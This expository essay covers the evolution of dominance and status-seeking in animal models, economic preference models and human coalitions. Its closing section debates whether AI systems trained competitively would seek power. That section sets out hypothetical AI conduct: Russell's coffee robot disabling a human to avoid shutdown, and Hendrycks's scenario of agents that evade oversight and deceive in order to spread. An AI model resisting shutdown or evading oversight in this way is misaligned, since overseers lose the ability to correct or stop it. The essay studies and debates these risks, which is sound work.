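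The animals that gave up early did so partly because they generalised from their defeats, a pattern called the loser effect. Leimar and Bshary tested this by pairing each survivor with an inexperienced stranger of exactly equal strength. High-ranking animals tended to win and low-ranking ones tended to lose, and this effect was strongest where giving up had been most worthwhile.

A hierarchy forms only if fighting can injure or kill. When Leimar and Bshary removed both injuries and deaths, the animals never stopped fighting, and fighting ability no longer affected who reproduced.

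#### Competing with the group or with the whole population

In a companion paper, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (2022), Leimar and Bshary also let dominant animals evolve how strongly they interfered with the reproduction of those below them. As with spite, the benefit of interfering depends on whom they compete with. Competition is local if, for example, the females in a herd will have 16 calves whichever males father them, so a male that keeps others from mating can father more of the 16. It is global if each female's success depends only on the food she gathers and her calves compete with calves from every herd, so driving a neighbour off her food gains her very little.

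Interference almost vanished under global competition and became very strong under local competition. The reward that animals felt from being aggressive also changed:

| Competition | Fighting does not harm parenting | Fighting harms parenting |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Half local, half global | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Local | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The penalty for fighting an equal opponent averages about 1 on the same scale, so none of these animals enjoys an even fight. The penalty is about 0.6 against an opponent one standard deviation weaker. An animal with a reward of 0.57 is roughly indifferent to that fight, and one with a reward of 0.95 enjoys it.

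Animals fought about ten times as much under local competition with no harm to parenting as under global competition with such harm. This difference can't be attributed to the reward for aggression alone, because the other traits evolved at the same time. The animals in all six versions also began life strongly inclined to attack. Before any learning, they would be aggressive in at least 98% of rounds against an opponent that looked equally strong.

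These are simulations, but some evidence from real animals suggests that contest strategies can rely on neurons involved in learning. The preprint *Neural circuits regulating social dominance implement a strategy* (2026) examines how male fruit flies decide to flee from a fight. The flies give up at random moments, with probabilities that match a strategy from evolutionary game theory. The circuit behind this decision includes dopamine neurons that biologists already associated with learning from unpleasant experiences, and silencing the circuit disrupted the onset of defeat. The finding concerns when a fly gives up, so it does not show that flies enjoy winning.

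### Motives that rivals can see

Economists reached a similar conclusion using what is usually called the indirect evolutionary approach. Güth and Yaari published an early version in 1992. In these models, people act on their preferences, their choices determine their material payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. A preference for something other than one's own payoff can spread if it leads other people to act in ways that raise that payoff.

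Suppose two bakers sell bread in the same street. Each tray earns a baker $14, minus $1 for every tray she bakes and $0.80 for every tray her rival bakes. If both maximise profit, each bakes 5 trays and earns $25.

Now suppose Carla overestimates her profit by $2 a tray, and her rival Dov knows it. Carla bakes about 6.2 trays. Dov expects a crowded market, so he cuts back to about 4.5. Carla earns $25.90 and Dov earns $20.50. Carla earns more because of her overconfidence, although she never considers it when making decisions.

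The example follows a model from Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, who prove a far more general result. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of distortion raises the player's true payoff. If τ measures the distortion, x is the player's own action, y is the rival's action and Π is the player's true payoff, then:

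dΠ/dτ = (∂Π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂Π/∂y)(dy/dτ)

The first term is what the player gains or loses by acting differently, and the second is the effect of the rival's response. With no distortion, the player is already choosing the best x, so a tiny change in x barely changes the player's payoff and the first term is zero, but the second term is almost never zero.

If Carla bakes 5.1 trays instead of 5 and Dov doesn't react, she loses one cent. If he reacts, he bakes 0.04 trays fewer, which earns her 16 cents.

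Heifetz and colleagues' examples include a concern for status, where a person gains satisfaction from doing more of something than the average person does. Their theorem implies that a population with no concern for status would rarely be stable, but not that selection favours people who want to exceed the average. Selection could instead favour a wish to stay below the average, just as it could favour altruism in one game and spite in another.

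*On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, by Kockesen, Ok and Sethi, identifies classes of games in which players who care about their earnings relative to others, as well as their own earnings, earn more than players who care only about their own.

The bakery is such a case. If Carla is envious and minds each dollar Dov earns as much as losing 50 cents herself, she bakes 6.1 trays, Dov bakes 4.6, and she again earns about $25.90. That is more than she would earn if she cared only about money.

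The gain doesn't last once every baker is overconfident. Heifetz and colleagues calculated how overconfident selection would make the bakers. With these numbers, every baker ends up overestimating profit by about $1.80 a tray and earning $21.70, less than the $25 each would earn if none of them were overconfident.

The proof makes small changes to actions that can vary continuously, such as the number of trays, so it does not directly cover games like hawk–dove, where a player has only two actions. It also applies to people who act through others. For example, a shop owner who only wants profit can gain by hiring a manager who loves to outsell competitors, provided they know what the manager is like.

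### Motives that stay hidden

Dov cut back because he knew about Carla's overconfidence. If he takes her for an ordinary baker, he bakes his usual 5 trays. She bakes 6, and her profit falls to $24, so her overconfidence now only costs her money.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) reaches the same conclusion for two-person games in general. When nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, where no player could earn more by changing only their own behaviour. People may still have odd preferences, but only ones that still lead to such behaviour.

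In their review *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude that evolution favours plain self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. In a small or poorly mixed population, people with a rare preference meet one another often enough for their treatment of each other to affect whether that preference spreads.

Most real motives are partly visible. Heifetz and colleagues studied bakers who see each other's bias imprecisely, with a limit on how large the error can be. Selection still did not eliminate the bias, and it also did not do so when the bakers could not see each other's bias in some of their meetings.

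Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare glimpse of an opponent's true preferences can upset an otherwise stable population. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that this depends on how much the glimpse reveals. If a glimpse reveals almost nothing, it makes no difference how often people get one.

People could also fake a motive. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can be useful as commitments. A customer who visibly loses his temper when cheated may be cheated less, even though his rages harm him more than losing the money would. If anyone could fake a convincing rage without any downside, calm customers could get the same protection, and shopkeepers would have little reason to take rage seriously. Heifetz and colleagues found that a bias can persist despite the possibility of faking if pretending lowers the pretender's payoff and larger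 pretences lower it more.

Spite and envy can also be harder to sustain when individuals see each other's motives. Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are fully visible, a population can be stable only if its members earn as much as they could together. The overconfident bakers fall well short of that, since two bakers who limited themselves to 3.9 trays each would earn $27.20.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains how a newcomer could spread through a population. It behaves like everyone else towards ordinary members but cooperates with its own kind, so it never does worse than ordinary members and sometimes does better.

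Heifetz and colleagues avoid this result because they allow only one kind of distortion at a time, varying only in degree. Their bakers can be more or less overconfident, but they can't be overconfident with most rivals and restrained with a few. The newcomer has to recognise its own kind and follow two rules. If that is hard enough to learn or carry out, a simple taste for beating others might survive.

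The simulated animals of McNamara and colleagues stay in the same small group for many rounds, which is why they only seem to break the rule about hidden preferences. None of them can see what another finds rewarding, but an animal that overvalues food keeps playing hawk, and its companions learn from their injuries what Dov learned by knowing Carla. If each contest were against a new stranger from a large population, the animal would get hurt just as often, but other animals would meet the opponents it had made more cautious.

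## Human status-seeking and coalitions: evolutionary accounts and their evidence

In nearly all the models described so far, each competitor acts alone. But people recruit help, so an account of human status has to explain alliances as well as the desire for status. For example, two colleagues can outvote a third, and a village can refuse to obey its strongest man.

### Outwitting, copying and ganging up

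The biologist Richard Alexander argued that once humans had weapons, fire and shelter, other humans became the main threat to their survival and reproduction. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this view in 2005. On this view, a family that could track others' friendships and grudges could recruit more allies in a dispute, so its neighbours needed the same skill to compete. If this is right, human intelligence should be especially good at social problems. It should also have kept growing even when the climate and food supply were stable, because human rivals kept improving.

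The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is older and covers all primates. Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later elaborated the idea. A young baboon, for example, may scream as if an adult had attacked it, so that its mother chases the adult away from some food. If large brains evolved for such tricks, species that deceive more should have larger ones. The review *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) reports that deception is more frequent in species with a relatively larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. It also objects that if companions mostly exploit one another, the hypothesis doesn't explain why primates live in close-knit groups rather than loose herds.

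Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, turned the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis into a mathematical model. Genes shape males' brains, and males compete for mates using strategies they invent or learn from others. At first few strategies exist, so a male with a good brain has little to learn. Once there are enough, larger brains become an advantage. Males with larger brains invent and remember more strategies, so brain size and the number of strategies increase rapidly until the disadvantages of a large brain stop the growth. In the model, considerable intelligence could evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

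This process does not require devious strategies. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses the same model to argue that any demanding skill would do, provided people learn it from one another and it brings them more offspring. Toolmaking could have driven brain growth just as intrigue could. The comparative evidence is also narrow, since according to *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the link between group size and brain size does not hold outside the primates.

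Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige starts from copying rather than outwitting, and proposes that learners defer to skilled people in exchange for the chance to learn from them. It predicts that the skills that attract deference will change as different skills become useful. The Tsimane, who hunt and garden in the Bolivian Amazon, fit this well. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that men there gain prestige from oratory, leadership and hunting, and now also from knowing how to get goods from markets and find their way around town.

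*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats the Machiavellian and copying accounts as two explanations of the same expansion in human brains, each involving a self-reinforcing process. Brain size alone therefore can't distinguish between them.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm tried to explain why most known hunter-gatherer bands have only weak leaders, who help the group reach agreement, while great apes live in steep hierarchies. He argued that foragers still wish to dominate, but most can't expect to rule their band, so they would rather nobody did and join forces against anyone who tries. They may mock a man who starts giving orders, then exclude him and, in extreme cases, kill him by common agreement. On this account, equality needs constant enforcement and should fail wherever ordinary members can't unite.

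### How bystanders become allies

In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) used simulations to examine whether such a coalition could form among individuals who don't plan it. Members of the simulated groups range in fighting strength from 0 to 10. Each member also has an affinity for every other member, which starts at zero and can become positive or negative.

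A conflict begins when one member picks a quarrel with another at random. Suppose Ruth and Omar quarrel. Each of the others has a 50% chance of noticing. Lena notices and considers helping one of the two at random, say Ruth. The chance that she helps depends on her affinity for Ruth. If she decides against it, she considers helping Omar in the same way, and she may help neither.

At an affinity of zero, the probability of help is 5%. It rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve as affinity grows, and falls towards zero as affinity becomes negative. If the curve is a standard logistic with the model's usual slope, the probability is 8% at an affinity of 1, 39% at 5 and 89% at 10.

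The number of people on a side matters more than how strong each one is. A side's strength is the average strength of its members multiplied by the square of their number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. If Ruth has a strength of 4 and Omar has 9, Ruth alone has a 4/13, or 31%, chance of winning. If Lena, who also has a strength of 4, joins Ruth, their side has a strength of 4 × 2² = 16 and a 16/25, or 64%, chance of winning.

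After the fight, members of the winning side raise their affinity for one another by 1, members of the losing side raise theirs by 0.5, and opponents lower theirs by 0.5. All affinities also fade towards zero by about 5% per unit of time, the period in which each member starts one quarrel on average. Lena and Ruth have just won together, so each is now more likely to help the other, which also makes them more likely to win again.

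Nobody here weighs costs against benefits, predicts the winner or checks who else has joined.

Whether alliances form depends on how often members take the same side in quarrels before their affinities fade. In a group of 20, about nine bystanders notice each quarrel, and at the start each has just under a 10% chance of joining a side. An average quarrel in such a group therefore attracts about 0.9 helpers, compared with 0.4 in a group of ten.

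Gavrilets and colleagues found that alliances emerged abruptly. Slightly larger groups, more attentive bystanders, greater readiness to help or slower forgetting could take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always backed each other. Members of the same alliance did about equally well, and their own strength made little difference. But success could differ greatly between alliances, so alliances alone did not make the group equal.

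### Why coalitions reward both dominance and resistance

In the model the winning side shares one unit of benefit equally. An ally raises the chance of winning but also takes a share. If everyone is equally strong, a person's average payoff from a fight is:

| | Opponent alone | Opponent has one ally | Opponent has two allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With one ally | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
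| With two allies | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

A person does best by bringing as many allies as the opponent has. When everyone fights alone, bringing a friend lowers a person's payoff from 0.50 to 0.40, but when opponents bring a friend, fighting alone gives a lower payoff than bringing one too. Alliances therefore show positive frequency dependence, meaning that bringing allies becomes more advantageous as more people do it.

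By the same arithmetic, both a bully and the people he bullies gain from forming coalitions. A chief with a strength of 9 beats a lone villager of strength 4 in 69% of fights. With one henchman, also of strength 4, he wins 87%. But the chief and his henchman win only 42% against three such villagers fighting together. Each of the three then gets 0.19 units on average, compared with 0.13 for a villager who faces the pair alone. The henchman therefore makes the chief's domination more reliable but also gives the villagers a stronger reason to combine.

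### When one alliance takes in everyone

Gavrilets and colleagues then let members die and newcomers replace them. A newcomer could inherit some of a parent's friendships and enmities, or copy the affinities of a role model.

When newcomers inherited few of their parents' ties, a few alliances persisted, gaining and losing members as people died. Gavrilets and colleagues compare this to the alliances of wild chimpanzees in Uganda and of bottlenose dolphins. When newcomers inherited most of their parents' ties, the largest alliance grew. Its members won more conflicts, so they had more children or more imitators, who joined the same alliance and made it larger. Within several generations it could include the whole group, and strong and weak members had very similar success.

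The alliance sometimes fell apart once it included everyone, because every quarrel was then between allies. While at least one outsider remained, members had kept winning together against that person, which raised their affinity for one another and made it more equal across the alliance.

Whether a universal alliance can last depends partly on the average of the four changes in affinity. Both the simulations and a simplified calculation suggest that universal alliances are unstable when this average is negative. With the usual values, it is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4, or 0.125. If losing together lowered affinity between companions by 0.5 instead of raising it by 0.5, the average would be −0.125.

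According to Boehm, foragers resent being ruled. This model shows that a band could become equal through competition among individuals who have no desire for equality. It leaves open whether real foragers have that desire.

The step from apes to humans is the least secure part. Better memory and closer attention to other people's quarrels could have moved human groups past the threshold, but this assumes that apes lie on one side of it and humans on the other, which Gavrilets and colleagues say researchers still have to check. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* adds that the affinities have no explicit connection with language, which many researchers think was important in the change.

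Gavrilets and colleagues also suggest why equality later gave way to kings. Once a few people controlled weapons and stored food, the number of fighters mattered less, so people gained less by forming coalitions.

### Does rank bring more children?

Natural selection could have shaped a desire for rank only if rank helped people leave descendants. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine obscure the link between status and reproduction. They counted physical size or strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as signs of status.

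The average association was 0.19, on a scale that is almost the same as a correlation when values are small, so status would account for about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. Status therefore predicts one man's family size poorly, but selection can act on small differences over many generations.

Status was associated with reproduction about as strongly among foragers (0.18) as among people who garden with simple tools (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). The association was 0.29 among herders, but only 15 results came from them and the difference was not statistically significant. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross et al., 2023) likewise found that the inequality of reproduction varied little with how people got their food across 90 human populations. People foraged for most of human history, and if ancestral foragers were as equal as many recent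 ones, status might have had little effect on reproduction until farming produced large differences in wealth. The association should then be weaker among foragers today, which these results do not show.

Marriage customs mattered more:

| Association of men's status with | Societies with polygyny | Societies without |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
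| Number of partners, or early marriage | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Child survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

For male primates other than humans, von Rueden and Jaeggi calculated an effect size of 0.80, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66. The comparison is rough because the primate figure comes from one dataset and covers only mating. Still, the gap between humans and other primates is large, as Boehm's account would predict if coalitions limit how much a high-ranking man can take. Women's choice of partners and people's dependence on one another for food could also have reduced high-ranking men's advantage.

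High rank can bring men reproductive benefits even without accumulated wealth. Among the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa who store little property, *Polygyny without wealth* found that popularity in gift-giving games predicted which men had more than one wife. Among the Tsimane, both dominant and prestigious men have more children within marriage and more affairs, but only the prestigious men's children are more likely to survive.

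The main analysis doesn't include women, but research on other mammals suggests that female rank matters too. Shivani et al. combined 444 results from 86 species in *Dominance rank and female reproductive success* and found that high rank consistently benefited females, although they warn that journals may have favoured positive results.

These studies found that status, and the traits that help people gain it, correlated with reproductive success. That makes an evolved desire for status plausible, but none of the studies measured how much anyone wanted status. A strong man may lead a raid because others ask him to, and his children may thrive because he is strong.

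### Do people want status for itself?

Anderson and colleagues reviewed evidence for a human desire for status. In one set of studies, people whose friends, colleagues or neighbours respected them one standard deviation more reported well-being almost half a standard deviation higher. Business students became happier if their standing was higher in their first workplace than in their class, and less happy if it was lower. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted well-being in every region. The link held when researchers controlled for how accepted people felt.

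Choices are better evidence of a motive than happiness is, and some people do choose rank over money. In one survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. Most also believed that others judged them by their titles, so they may have expected the title to benefit them later.

The auctions in *Pyrrhic victories*, by van den Bos, Golka and colleagues (2013), involved actual losses. Each participant saw an estimate of an item's value and knew the estimate's maximum error. With an estimate of 40 and a maximum error of 5, the true value lay between 35 and 45. The highest bidder paid his bid and received the true value. Since the highest bidder has usually seen too high an estimate, the best strategy is to bid the lowest possible value, here 35.

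In the second of two experiments, all participants learned this rule and passed a test on it. Over 70 auctions, the 23 men in the analysis still overbid by 36% of the possible error on average, which in this example means bidding 36.80. They ended about 10 units down. The more strongly a man said he felt about winning or losing to others, the more he overbid (a correlation of 0.47), while his feelings about the money were almost unrelated to his overbidding.

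To describe how bids changed from round to round, van den Bos and colleagues used a learning model in which the value of an outcome is:

- after a win: true value − bid + w
- after a loss: −l

Here w is the pleasure of winning and l is the pain of losing, apart from any money. Both were estimated to be above zero in the first experiment. A learner who felt neither would settle on the best bid. The term w has the same role as the inflated reward for winning in the simulations by McNamara and colleagues, but here researchers estimated it from people's behaviour.

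Men who thought they were facing students from a rival university bid higher than a control group. But they bid no higher in auctions with more of those rivals, which weighs against the idea that they were bidding to beat them. Men with more testosterone also overbid more, mainly when their levels of the stress hormone cortisol were low. Van den Bos and colleagues only measured the hormones, so they could not show that testosterone caused the overbidding, and a sample of 23 men is too small to establish the pattern reliably.

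The auctions are good evidence of sacrifice, as are the commissions that Larkin's salespeople gave up. But the auctions are weaker evidence of persistence, because the screen showed the winner's photograph to the other players. Participants believed these players were real people at their own university, and a man may care what people he could meet again think of him. He may also have wanted to win rather than to rank high.

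Huberman, Loch and Önçüler's experiment better addressed the possibility that people seek status for its later benefits, because the status reward was applause from strangers. Anderson and colleagues report that participants in five countries gave up money for the applause, though the amount varied by country.

Examples of status-seeking that carries over from one setting to another are easy to find, since people care about respect at work, among friends and in their neighbourhoods. But respect is useful in all those places, so people may seek it in each one for its usefulness there.

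Taken together, this evidence makes a drive for respect likely but gives much less support for a drive to dominate. Anderson and colleagues, whose review leaves dominance out, note that the desire for power, unlike the desire for status, varies greatly between people. Some seek power and others avoid it.

### Could people simply learn to want status?

A child whose classmates respect her gets picked first, hears the gossip early and can borrow a bicycle. She could learn to want respect as she learns to want money, with no inherited taste for either. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that high-status people everywhere receive attention, privileges and scarce goods, so even a reader who rejects evolutionary arguments should expect the desire for status to be widespread. Finding that desire in 123 countries therefore doesn't show whether it is inherited or learned. Controlling for acceptance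 doesn't show this either, because acceptance is only one of the benefits of status.

The learned version predicts that the desire for status will fade if status stops bringing benefits, but a laboratory session is too short to show this. Someone who has found respect useful for 20 years won't unlearn the desire for it in an hour of auctions. A fairer test would keep people for months in a group where everyone could see that rank brought no benefits, and measure whether they gradually stopped paying for it.

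Learning can also strengthen an existing desire for status. In *Status-impact assessment*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2023) asked 815 people in India and 822 in the United States how various acts and traits would affect their standing. Those whose answers best matched other people's ratings also wanted status more. Perhaps ambitious people pay closer attention to what affects status. Durkee and colleagues suggest that judging this well could also increase the desire for status by helping people win it more often.

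Perhaps the most likely explanation is that people inherit a pleasure in being respected and learn what earns respect where they live. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, participants who had been thinking about getting ahead in a company overrated their intelligence and teamwork but not their athletic or artistic skills. This result fits that explanation, but a purely learned desire for respect could also produce it.

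### Objections to adaptive explanations

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists too readily invent a use for every trait and then treat the story as an explanation. Some traits are by-products, such as the red colour of blood, which results from the chemistry of haemoglobin. A desire for status might similarly be a by-product of wanting food, safety and company, combined with a general ability to learn how to get them.

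Defenders of adaptive explanations reply that good ones make predictions that can fail. For example, one evolutionary hypothesis was that status mattered much less to foragers' reproduction, and von Rueden and Jaeggi's data went against it. That answers the charge of mere storytelling, but the data don't rule out the by-product explanation, which also allows high-status men to have more children.

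Living foragers are also imperfect stand-ins for ancestral ones. Many live on poor land that farmers did not want, and some are monogamous partly because of contact with Christianity. Von Rueden and Jaeggi point out that if poor land has made recent foragers more equal, status may have mattered more in the past. Data from living foragers could therefore understate the support for the adaptive account, but nobody can observe how much status mattered among ancestral foragers.

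A further objection is that, however many children a chief has, selection changes a population only if they inherit the traits that made him a chief. Some of those traits may depend on combinations of genes that sexual reproduction breaks up. Von Rueden and Jaeggi accept this, and add that selection could instead favour a flexible rule, such as seeking status when one is strong or clever enough to get it. Ambition would then depend on circumstances, as the learning account also predicts.

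### Where frequency dependence matters

Selection for rank may be directional, even though rank is always relative. Directional selection favours more of a trait however common the trait already is. For example, sharp eyesight helps a hunter whether or not his neighbours see well.

The growth of alliances relies most clearly on frequency dependence. In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, members of large alliances succeed because their alliances are large. Membership spreads as children adopt it from parents or role models, so no gene for forming alliances has to spread.

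Resistance to bullies may show the opposite pattern. In a band that already restrains bullies, one more resister adds little and risks a beating, so a person can gain by letting others resist. If too many people do this, bullying returns. The alliance model largely avoids this problem because only those who join a winning side share the benefit.

The Machiavellian arms race falls in between, because a trick is worth less once rivals know it. But in Gavrilets and Vose's model, a more capable brain keeps its advantage until its drawbacks offset the benefit, and selection favors greater capability across the whole population. Copying is closer still to the eyesight case, because a better way to string a bow helps whoever learns it. Competition affects only how much deference learners must give in return, since an expert with ten would-be pupils can expect more than an expert with two.

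The evidence on the desire for status mostly fits directional selection. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that men with more status had more children in every type of subsistence they compared. To show frequency dependence, researchers would need to compare groups where ambition is common with groups where it is rare. One pair of societies hints at such an effect. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not, although both peoples live by gardening in similar political conditions. Aggression may have helped men less where more of them were aggressive, but the two societies could differ in many other ways.

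Directional selection tends to leave nearly everyone with a trait, while negative frequency dependence can preserve a mixture, as it does with hawks and doves. The desire for respect is widespread, which looks like the result of directional selection. The desire for power, which some people have and others lack, looks more like the result of negative frequency dependence, although differences in upbringing or strength could produce the same variation.

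## The dispute over whether AI systems would want to dominate

If competition within groups gave people a taste for rank, competitive training might give one to AI agents. That argument has four premises:

1. Human motives to dominate came from competition within groups.
2. Competitive training shares the features of that competition that mattered.
3. Such training produces a motive, and not only a strategy for the training game.
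4. The motive persists when people put the agent to work elsewhere.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. A reader who thinks each premise is 70% likely if the earlier ones are true should put the chance that all four are true at 24%. AI systems could also seek power for reasons unrelated to competition, so this figure is not the chance that they will seek power.

Even the premise that humans have a drive to dominate is open to doubt, because the evidence for a drive for respect is much better. If people inherited a pleasure in other people's approval, and status-seeking follows from that, a game that rewards only points may lack the feature that leads humans to seek status.

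Competitive training doesn't come up in most of the best-known arguments about whether machines would want to dominate, but those arguments still help show which premises are in dispute.

### Intelligence without ambition

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two seem linked because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal get what it wants without making it want anything. They argue that AI systems did not go through the natural selection that gave animals their survival instincts, so the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

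Elephants are one of their examples. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence alone can't explain the fighting.

The elephant example supports Zador and LeCun's view of intelligence, but it also supports the premise that competition produces dominance. They conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Testosterone may help produce this behaviour in bull elephants, but competition for mates would explain why selection favoured bodies that work this way. Their argument therefore offers little reassurance to developers who train agents by competition.

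Their argument is strongest against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine will want to rule. It leaves open what happens if developers recreate the competition. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, similarly contrasts the evolutionary history of humans with the engineered history of AI systems, but engineers can also train systems by making them compete. Language models could also pick up human motives by imitating the human-written text they learn from.

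### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

Russell relied on instrumental convergence, an argument Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had developed earlier. According to this argument, almost any goal gives an agent reasons to seek power, gather resources and stay switched on.

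Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the human will switch the robot off with probability q, the robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan whenever q is above zero, even if the robot was built without hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

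Pressing the button has no downside in this example, but Zador objected that attacking people would be dangerous for a real robot. People might retaliate, or might already have built other robots to protect themselves. If r is the chance that an attack makes the robot fail, the robot should press the button only when r is smaller than q. A robot with a 1% chance of being switched off and a 5% chance of failing if it attacks should leave the human alone.

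LeCun objected that nobody competent would build such a machine without safeguards. Suppose its designers subtract a penalty K for pressing the button. The robot then presses only if:

q − r > K

Since q can't be more than 1, a penalty of 1 is enough to stop it from ever pressing.

However, a penalty for pressing the button doesn't cover locking the kitchen door. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

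They also disagreed about what to learn from Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he thought this showed that people correct a bad objective when they see its effects. Russell took the same history as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both readings fit, because Facebook made the mistake and was still able to fix it, which might not be possible with a system that could resist correction.

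The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not.

Russell's argument doesn't rely on any of the four premises. A robot trained alone could have a reason to stop people from switching it off, so proving that competition never creates a drive for control wouldn't answer him. But his example isn't evidence that competition does create one. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. A robot with a drive for control would still want control after the delivery.

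### The orangutan example

LeCun also claimed that goals an agent adopts only as means to other goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones. He argued that otherwise animals that don't live in groups, such as orangutans, would show domination behaviour, which he said they don't.

Male orangutans do compete for dominance. Some adult males grow large cheek pads called flanges. According to *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (2024), these males weigh 50 to 90 kg, up to twice as much as males without flanges, and they either avoid one another or fight, causing wounds. *No More Sneaking Around*, a 2026 review, mentions severe injuries from these fights, even though the males' ranges overlap and they don't necessarily defend territories.

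Rank also affects who breeds. *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* describes how, on Sumatra, the locally dominant flanged male attracts fertile females with long calls. If a lower-ranking flanged male calls, the dominant male may hear him and chase him away. The dominant male can stay with a female for weeks and get nearly all the matings, so other flanged males probably father almost no young.

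Zador and LeCun's essay notes that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. LeCun could still cite the females, who, according to the essay, don't seek dominance. But a female who forages alone has little use for subordinates, so her behaviour can't show whether animals that would benefit from power are only weakly motivated to seek it as a means to other goals. A useful example would be an animal that could gain a lot from power, understood this, and still didn't seek it.

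LeCun is right that a means is less persistent than a goal, but it can matter almost as much as the goal while it is useful. If the coffee robot were certain that someone would otherwise switch it off, it would accept any loss smaller than the value of the coffee to prevent that.

And if built-in motives really are stronger, it becomes more important to know whether competitive training can build one in.

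### Selection among AI products

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends partly on the claim that AI systems don't go through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they will once companies start using them.

He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary and pass on some of their traits, and some traits must lead to more copies than others. AI systems can meet all three, because companies use many different systems, copy features from the ones that do well, and drop the rest.

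In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, companies give their agents goals along with limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less careful one says "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can also break the law when that would help it. The less careful company does better, and its rivals copy it. They also stop checking their agents' decisions, because checking is slow. Over many generations, agents that deceive people, protect themselves and seek power become more common. A few developers who build altruistic agents can't prevent this, since other agents will outcompete theirs.

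The process could be quick. Suppose 1% of agents have the looser limit, and their numbers relative to the others grow by 5% each time companies replace their agents. They would make up half of all agents after about 94 rounds of replacement. But if companies also caught and withdrew 6% of them in every round, their numbers relative to the others would shrink by about 1% a round. So whether selection favours the looser limit depends on how often people catch misbehaviour and what they do about it.

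Hendrycks expects the most influential agents to be selfish, but a system can be selfish in his sense without having a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, counts a trait as selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at humans' expense. By that definition, an AI system behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, even if it does so because they asked. Like the wasp that attacks by reflex, such a system could spread through selection without wanting rank.

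### The reply from domestication

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, but it has produced many meek, obedient animals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this example against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). People often kill a dog that attacks them, or keep it from breeding, so aggression towards humans lowers a dog's chances of reproducing. The traits that selection favors depend on who controls reproduction and what they want.

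People currently decide which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw. GPT-4 did not have to defeat other language models for GPT-5 to be developed. If customers and regulators prefer obedient systems, competition between companies can favour obedience.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that a competitive market can make a product safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Airlines also compete partly on their safety records.

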